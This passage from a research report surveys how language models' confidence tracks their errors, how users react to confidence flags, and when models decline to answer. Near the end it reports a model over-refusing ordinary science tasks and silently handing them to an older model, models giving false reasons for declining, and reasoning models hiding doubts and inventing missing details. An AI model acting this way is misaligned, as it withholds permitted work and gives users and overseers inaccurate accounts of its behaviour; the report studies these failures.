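In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They generated 15 further replies to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. The table gives ranking scores averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

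| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes on two models | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does well on errors that vary but slightly worse than guessing on repeated ones, because repeated errors have an entropy of about zero while some right answers vary. The probe does better on repeated errors, but these scores come from training and testing it on the same set of questions. When Tan and colleagues tested it on the other set, its average for repeated errors fell to 0.75.

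Adding a second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The car experiment suggests that rewording the question might also help, and Farquhar and colleagues propose this as an extension of their method.

Repeated errors may become more important as models improve. In Tan's comparison, larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. A model can also have the right answer and still give a false one with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43% of false answers to questions the models could otherwise answer correctly came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure.

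### How well recent models do

Companies publish little about how well their models' confidence tracks error. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in reports on nine models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had each model state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models were graded by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An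 answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newest Google models tested. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

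The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence, so a useful baseline is what each would have scored by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, for a baseline of 0.143, and the volunteer got 70.5% right, for a baseline of 0.208. Their final scores were almost the same, so the volunteer improved more on the baseline, which means the volunteer's confidence did more than Gemini's to separate right answers from wrong ones.

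Models are much worse calibrated on questions at the edge of their ability. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Average stated confidence ranged from 51% for GPT-5 nano to 94% for a Qwen model, and calibration errors ranged from 47 to 85 points.

Ranking has been mediocre too. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found most ranking scores between 0.70 and 0.85. Their examples include GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which companies have since replaced, so newer models may do better.

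### What training on human preferences does

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it on example conversations and on people's judgments of which replies are better. This training makes it a more helpful assistant but usually worsens its calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the second stage of training, using the probabilities they gave to the answer options on a general knowledge test. With the usual chat format, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average calibration error rose from 6 to 22 points. The increase in calibration error ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Because the comparison covers the whole second stage, it can't show how much of that increase came from training on human preferences.

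Research suggests two ways that training on people's preferences could contribute to overconfidence. The software that predicts which replies people will like tends to favour confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Training also shifts probability to the preferred reply from alternatives that may be right. Preferences are probably not the only cause, because *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that overconfidence also grew when training rewarded answers that software could check.

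Models are overconfident partly because they are rating their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on the measure. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by copying the answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right. The researchers did not report whether this makes confidence scores better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

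### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model that reports 60% confidence in an answer should decline to give it if the penalty for a mistake is large enough. Wang and colleagues tested whether models do this by telling them that a right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a set number of points, up to 100. With a penalty of 10, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's confidence is above 10/11, or about 91%, and a penalty of 100 raises that threshold to about 99%.

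The models almost never declined, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference. Wang and colleagues then had software discard any answer whose stated confidence was too low. On the hardest questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5 mini's average, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so declining every question would have been better. The stated confidence was useful but too high for this rule to work properly.

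Kumaran and colleagues found that models use their confidence to decide whether to decline a question. They measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. The researchers also altered the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing these states towards high confidence reduced the share of declined questions to 7.0%, and pushing them towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

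Differences in method help reconcile these results. Kumaran and colleagues mainly measured confidence from word probabilities, which ranked answers better than the models' own ratings did. The two measures correlated only weakly. Their instructions also encouraged declining or stated a cutoff, whereas Wang and colleagues left the models to work out the cutoff from the penalty. Even a stated cutoff worked unevenly. Gemma rarely declined until the researchers reworded the instruction, while GPT-4o was far too cautious, declining about half the time when it was 80% confident and the cutoff was only 46%. For a product, it seems safer to calculate the confidence and have separate software apply the cutoff.

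### What a warning flag would mark

Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and it flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones, 130 in all, so only 27% of the flagged answers are wrong. It misses the other 15 wrong answers.

The same flag becomes less informative as errors become rarer:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong and marked | Right but marked | Share of marked answers that are wrong | Wrong and unmarked |
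|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% | 60 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% | 30 |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% | 15 |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 13% | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% | 3 |

When errors fall from 50 to 10, the flag still marks 106 answers instead of 130, because nearly all the marks are false alarms. A company that improves its model without changing the flag will show users almost as many warnings, but only one in 15 will be on a wrong answer.

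The flag in this example is also better than most. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, the flag's ranking score is about 0.90, equal to that of Obeso and colleagues' best probe. A detector with a score of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy, would catch about 44% of errors at the same rate of false alarms. With 50 wrong answers in 1,000, it would mark 22 and miss 28.

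Developers can reduce false alarms by marking only the most doubtful answers, but the flag then misses more errors. If the flag in the table marked 2% of right answers instead of 10%, it would catch about 40% of wrong ones instead of 70%. With 10 errors in 1,000 answers, it would mark about 24 answers, four of them wrong, and miss the other six errors.

Marking individual claims makes false alarms even more common. If a system wrongly flags 10% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, 72% of completely correct AI Overviews with the typical 12 claims would carry at least one warning.

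## Whether confidence displays help readers catch wrong answers

When errors are rare, even a good detector flags more right answers than wrong ones. Readers may start ignoring the flags after checking a few and finding nothing wrong, or they may assume that an unflagged answer is correct. Researchers have studied both reactions to cockpit and control-room alarms for decades, and several teams have now tested similar warnings on AI-generated answers.

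### Alarms and their silence

An alarm can affect what people do even when it stays silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. Someone with a smoke detector complies by leaving the house when it goes off, and relies on it by going to sleep when it is silent.

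Readers comply with a warning when they check or reject the marked answer, and they rely on the display when they accept an unmarked answer without checking. In theory, compliance should depend on how many marked answers are wrong, and reliance on how many unmarked answers are right. Experiments disagree about how separate the two are, because in some of them false alarms also made people less likely to trust the absence of a warning.

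People respond less to alarms that are often false. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm reported faulty containers. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. By the second half of the experiment, students responded to nearly all alarms if at least 70% were true, but to only about 16% if 10% were true. Of the 35 students for whom half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

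This was sensible for most of them, because they could not check whether an alarm was true and responding took time away from another task. In a second experiment, people could compare each alarm with the plant's data, and they ignored far fewer. This remained true in a third experiment where checking took more effort, although a heavier workload affected how people responded. Readers of generated answers can usually check a warning too, but many are probably busy with something else.

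In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alarm that shows how likely a fault is instead of only switching on or off. People used it while doing a separate tracking task. The graded alarm could improve how they divided their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

Later research suggests that grading mostly prevents needless responses. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave each of 44 students one of three alarms in a similar simulated plant. All three alarms detected faults equally well, and each issued 68 alerts per 100 containers, about 43% of them true. The table shows how many alerts of each kind the students acted on.

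| Alarm | Red | Amber | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level of alert | 38 of 68 | – | – |
| Two levels | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 |

People with the graded alarms took fewer unnecessary actions but missed about as many faults. With three levels, about six of the 34 yellow alerts (18%) were true, and people acted on only one yellow alert. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that people treated yellow as green. If so, a single-level alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. An answer page with several colours of warning could have the same problem if readers took the mildest colour as permission to accept the answer.

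### Coloured figures and a second question

The most encouraging result for generated answers comes from the second car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues. This time, all 120 participants used a language model to choose between pairs of SUVs. The researchers used GPT-3, an older model than in the first experiment, because they needed word probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-3.5. One group saw plain answers. The second group saw answers with measurements marked in red if their probability was 50% or lower. The third group saw the same red markings, with all other measurements marked in green.

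All three groups did well on the first two comparisons, for which the model's figures were mostly right. On the third, where the model's first reply was often wrong, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks.

The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Nineteen people who saw plain answers asked the model for a direct comparison on both the second and third tasks. All of them chose correctly on the second task and wrongly on the third, and only two asked a useful follow-up question. Among people who saw coloured answers and asked for a direct comparison, 5 of 24 followed up on the second task and 15 of 31 on the third. They therefore checked more often when they needed to, so the colours helped them detect errors rather than just making them more suspicious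 in general. On average, people rated the tool's reliability 4.1 out of 5 with plain answers and 3.8 to 4.0 with coloured ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the experiment tested the colours under unusually good conditions. The researchers put the true measurements in the model's instructions for every question except the first on the third task. The model was therefore confident when it was right and often uncertain when it was wrong, so people rarely saw a red mark on a true figure. Anyone who asked again on the third task also got the true measurements, because the instructions now included them. A real product might repeat its mistake, and Tan and colleagues found that some errors recur in every reply. The result also depends on one misleading comparison, as in the first car experiment. Even in these conditions, 16 of the 31 people did not follow up, and more than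 40% of those with colours chose the wrong car.

### Putting doubt into words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own sentences. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, where they asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Microsoft's Copilot had answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw plain answers. Two other groups saw doubt expressed at the start of half the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

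People who saw plain AI answers were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who sometimes saw first-person doubt. With impersonal doubt the figure was 67.9%, but the improvement over plain answers could be due to chance. The group without AI scored highest, at 74.2%. That group reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw plain AI answers.

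The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. The table shows d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias), calculated from the researchers' estimates of how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The values are rough because the breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory.

| Group and answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
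|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, no doubt in the answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, doubt in the answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no doubt in the answer | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, doubt in the answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In both groups, people accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers when the answer began with doubt, which is why c falls. They did not get measurably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With first-person wording d′ hardly changed, and with impersonal wording it fell by an amount that could be due to chance. A random warning could improve d′ only by getting people to look for evidence. People in the first-person group reported more web searches when an answer began with doubt (34% of the time, compared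 with 23%), but the increase was evidently too small to make a clear difference.

The first-person group also did better than people who saw plain answers when the answers expressed no doubt. Occasionally seeing "I'm not sure" may have made the group more careful with every answer, or its members may have been better at the task to begin with. This complicates the finding that first-person wording works better. It had the larger effect on overall results, but impersonal wording had the larger effect on the answers that contained it. The impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of those answers and 84.7% of its other answers. The first-person group agreed with 73.4% and 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

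The impersonal group also showed a hint of reliance. Its members accepted answers with no stated doubt more readily (c = 1.04) than people who never saw any stated doubt (0.82). If some answers come with a warning, the rest may look safer. A participant in the first-person group described this way of thinking: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the product. Their average rating for willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people shown plain answers and 3.36 for those shown impersonal doubt. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to choose impersonal wording, even though it did less for accuracy. People in the first-person group were more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's limitations, while those in the impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting sources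 or a hard question.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty about the same answers to eight medical questions. One group saw red shading behind individual words, darker for less probable ones, with a slider to hide the fainter marks. A second group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. A third group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. The diagram's scores and the bar used percentages the model had generated when prompted for them.

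| Display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.2% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Shaded words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Score for each step | 81.6% | 50.6% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 0.57 | 0.45 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall than people who saw no display. Their d′ was practically the same and their c was 0.27 higher, which is the pattern expected if the shading reassured them. This is odd, because the shading was meant to signal doubt. An answer with a few red words also contains many unshaded ones, and readers may have taken those as verified, but the researchers did not test this. Participants disagreed about the shading, though some used it to decide what to check.

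People who saw scores for each step checked answers less. Link clicks fell from an estimated 0.56 per question without a display to 0.32, and web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. But people with these scores searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while people with shaded words or no display showed no significant difference. The scores may therefore have directed checks towards the answers that needed them. People with the scores ended up less confident in their own answers and no more accurate.

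The bar for the whole answer has the lowest d′ in the table, 0.41 lower than with no display, but it may have done no harm. The margin of error on that difference is at least ±0.38, and the researchers found no significant difference between displays in how much people's agreement depended on whether the AI was right. None of the displays measurably improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the bar to 65.7% with no display, but groups of 48 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

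The uncertainty scores themselves may have been poor. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to filter for answers with accurate scores, so as to reflect how current methods behave, including their tendency to be overconfident about wrong answers. The study therefore shows what people do with realistic scores from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but not what they would do with better ones.

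### What readers think "confidence" means

An interface can also show a simple label, such as "high confidence". Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. They then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one question and answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most screenshots included an indicator of high or low confidence that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The indicators included labels, speech bubbles, percentages (85% or 30%) and cautious wording alongside sources.

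On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The same people's average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The arbitrary labels changed ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and neither changed them much. The labels' effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. Some of the mistakes weren't subtle, such as recommending watering a snake plant every day or calculating acceleration by multiplying force by mass.

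The participants only rated a screenshot and had no reason to look anything up, so the experiment can't show whether a low-confidence label would lead people to check an answer they needed. Several of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would use a label that way. One wanted it to show "how much research I should put in myself".

In the interviews, people also disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages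 received the lowest average trust rating of any indicator.

When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust in the company fell further if the indicator had shown high confidence. But the type of indicator stopped making a difference once people knew whether the answer was right. Ordinary users often never find out, so a misleading label could influence them for longer.

Confidence displays can also affect trust in ways that have little to do with the confidence level they show. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust whether it signalled high or low confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving accuracy. A low-confidence label may therefore have less effect at the end of a long, fluent answer.

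### Hiding doubtful text or explaining it

If software can identify a doubtful sentence, a designer can either mark it or leave it out. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Do and colleagues (2025) in which highlighting parts of an answer by how factual they were helped people check it and raised their trust. Other research they cite found that removing false information can also raise trust. The added trust may be appropriate if the remaining text is more accurate. But removing a sentence also hides the fact that the model produced something doubtful. If the software deletes a true exception to a medical rule, for instance, the reader sees a simpler rule and no sign that anything is missing.

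In another study that Warren and colleagues mention, highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

A mark may be more useful if it comes with an explanation of what could be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 people check two long generated texts, such as a biography or an account of a historical event, with five checks allowed per text. For one text, every sentence had a label for low, medium or high support. For the other, the system listed specific doubtful points in order of priority, described how each might be wrong (for example, a confused place name) and suggested how to check it.

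People wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct statements when they used the sentence labels, but only 0.13 when they used the explained points. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 with the explained points. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly with the explained points and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance. The explained points also marked fewer and smaller pieces of text, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from explaining doubts and how much from choosing the right ones. One participant complained that a low-confidence label on a sentence left them asking, "what exactly are you questioning?"

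The participants also described a drawback that alarm researchers would call reliance. One said they would never check a sentence for errors if the system had not marked it, and another admitted to reading unmarked text less carefully. Concentrating on the marked points was sensible because everyone had only five checks, but a reader with more time might still do the same.

### Why the results differ

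The marks in these experiments varied greatly in how well they matched the actual errors. Only the car experiment had marks accurate enough to show how much a good detector helps.

The impersonal group's results in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a better detector would help. When doubt appeared on a random half of the answers, people rejected about 40% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones, for a d′ of 0.98. If doubt had instead appeared on 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and people had reacted to it in the same way, they would have rejected 43% of wrong answers and 6% of right ones, for a d′ of 1.36. They would have caught few extra errors, and most of the benefit would have come from casting doubt on fewer right answers. The gain could be larger if people learned to take the warnings seriously, as the students in the chemical plant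 did when most alarms were true, but this is less likely where errors are rare.

What the detector estimates also matters. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code to which the model gave a low probability. A low probability may mean only that the same content could be worded in several ways, which gives a reader no reason to check it.

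Marking single figures in the car experiment may have worked partly because each red figure was a fact that people could ask about again. Shading single words in medical answers did not work, perhaps because the shading covered every kind of word, so a reader might see red behind a harmless "usually" and nothing behind a wrong dose. The whole-answer bar did not show people which part to check. Marking single claims that readers can look up is probably the most useful option, although no experiment has compared these displays using equally accurate signals.

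A warning also helps more when readers can easily check the answer. In the car experiment, people only had to ask another question. The medical questions were much harder to check, and one participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues reported verifying the answers carefully but got only half of them right. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, the success of the group without AI suggests that people could often find the answer online, but most people with AI answers did not search. Placing a relevant passage beside the doubtful claim would shorten that search. People whom Warren and colleagues interviewed often asked for sources alongside a confidence score to see the reason for the score.

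None of this helps with errors that the detector misses. Suppose readers reject 40% of wrong answers when there are no flags, so they catch 20 errors out of 50. A company then adds flags that mark 35 of them. If the lack of a flag reassures readers so much that they reject only 20% of the 15 unmarked errors, they will catch three of those instead of six. They would then have to catch 17 of the 35 marked errors, or 49%, to do as well as before. A team testing a confidence display should therefore measure how often people accept unmarked wrong answers, and compare this with how often they accept the same answers with the display off.

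## When the system declines to answer

Flags and labels leave a doubtful answer on the screen, and many readers accept it anyway. A system can instead abstain, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. Abstention is the closest a chatbot comes to a search engine's empty results page. A search engine shows that page whenever nothing matches the query, but a chatbot has to decide whether to answer. It can therefore answer a question it should have declined, or decline one it would have answered correctly.

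### Setting the threshold

The usual rule is to answer only when confidence is above a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a scoring rule for tests. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

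p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Declining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Answering then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average when the model is 80% sure, and loses 0.2 when it is 70% sure. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

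A product team can calculate the confidence threshold from the time that right answers save and wrong answers waste. Suppose a right answer saves the user 5 minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes 15. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 3 times the benefit of a right one, so the system should answer only when it is at least 75% confident. If readers catch 40% of the wrong answers and lose only a minute on each of those, the average wrong answer wastes 9.4 minutes and the threshold falls to about 65%. A display that helps people find errors therefore lets the system answer more questions.

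The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. With a threshold of 75%, an overconfident system would give every answer it rates at 80%, and if only 70% of those answers are right, it would lose points on them on average.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even 1%, therefore has a better expected score than declining. The table shows two hypothetical models that can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one declines and the other guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time.

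| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but its marking scheme may still rate it below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. A developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests will tend to produce one that guesses. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests wouldn't change this much, so they propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the tests that developers already compete on. They also want the instructions to state how confident a model should be before answering, as some school exams do. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold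 model scores best depends on the penalty, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair.

This argument rests on incentives and does not measure how many wrong answers the scoring causes. Kalai and colleagues give a second cause, which operates before any of this tuning. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it, and many people's birthdays appear in the training text once or never.

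Kalai and colleagues prove that after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, its error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the singleton rate. This rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training examples, divided by the number of examples. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

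The bound assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which this first stage of training encourages. It does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training has to teach the model to decline, and the usual tests give developers little reason to do so.

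### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 questions with no definite answer. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question.

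Models declined to answer nearly all of one set of questions whose answers are famously unknown, but almost none of a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama 3.1 models of three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) did about equally well on average. When models did decline, they were generally right to.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training. They often invented the details that a question left out. Their working sometimes included doubts that were missing from the final answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have missed the warning. Letting one of these models work for longer made it more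 accurate on solvable problems but did not make it decline more often.

The likely reason is that this training rewards the model for a correct final answer but not for recognising that a question has none. In Tülu 3, another family of models, abstention got worse during the training stage that used such rewards. An instruction describing when to decline made both kinds of model abstain more often, without many more mistaken refusals.

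These results are generous in one respect, because caveats and partial answers counted as abstention. The software that counted abstentions matched human labels 88% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Unanswerable questions also pose a different problem from answerable ones for which the model lacks the answer.

### What the newest models do when they don't know

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses questions of the second kind. It tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining doesn't change it, and the implied threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

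Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with a score of 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranks third with 46, although it gets the most questions right. The table shows how many questions each model answered wrongly and how many it declined, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
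|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one, which might be true for a film quiz but would not be for a drug reference. Leaving partial answers aside, about 7% of the answers Carbon gives are wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. Carbon's readers would see fewer errors but might be less alert to them, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

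Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right, including refusals, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. Fable's rate is about 69%, although only 22% of its replies are wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, 4%. Argon is not among the top three on the net score, so it probably got no more than about half the questions right and declined most of the rest.

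Google's models seem to have become less likely to answer when unsure, and Anthropic's more likely. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the earlier version of the test. The questions have changed since then, but probably not enough to explain a fall to 11%. The Decoder also reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure than its predecessors did, and that its rate rose to 50%. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model similarly declines less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

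### Declining the wrong questions

A system can lower its error rate by declining almost everything. On one task in HalluLens, a test that Nahar and colleagues describe in the study discussed below, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but it also wrongly declined 56.77% of the questions that had an answer.

A system that often declines to answer may still be unreliable when it does answer. Of the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, Ask Practical Law AI gave the fewest complete answers, yet nearly half of those contained hallucinations.

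How a question is asked can also affect whether a model declines to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three small commercial models on 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false and each with a definite answer. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options made little difference.

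The word used for declining made little difference. The models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models declined about two-thirds of the affected problems again on all three repeats. In 40.6% of the declined cases, the model had written the correct conclusion in its working before answering "Unknown".

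Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but did not. Their main evidence is that when they removed the extra option, the models got about 66% of the declined problems right. But a coin would get 50%, and a model that was 66% sure should decline if the threshold is 75%. The averages support a more favourable reading of the extra option:

| Options | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
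|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 79.4% | 20.6% | – | 58.8 | 17.6 |
| True, false or unknown | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% | 53.5 | 41.5 |

The extra option removed about 70% of the wrong answers. It lowered the score when a wrong answer lost one point and more than doubled it when a wrong answer lost three. The study shows that a developer can't treat "unknown" as a fixed property of a question, because a small change in the prompt can turn a third of the answers into refusals.

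Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had declined because of their own limits or because the problem had no answer. At least 94.6% of the time, the models responded that the problem had no answer, although every problem had one. An interface that shows users a model's reason for declining may therefore be showing them a false one.

Some refusals come from safety filters rather than missing knowledge. These filters block questions that resemble requests for help with weapons or hacking, sometimes by mistake. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test, flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". It passed these tasks to an older model, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Unless users learn why a system declined, they can't tell whether the answer is hard to find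 or the filter made a mistake.

### How people rate a refusal

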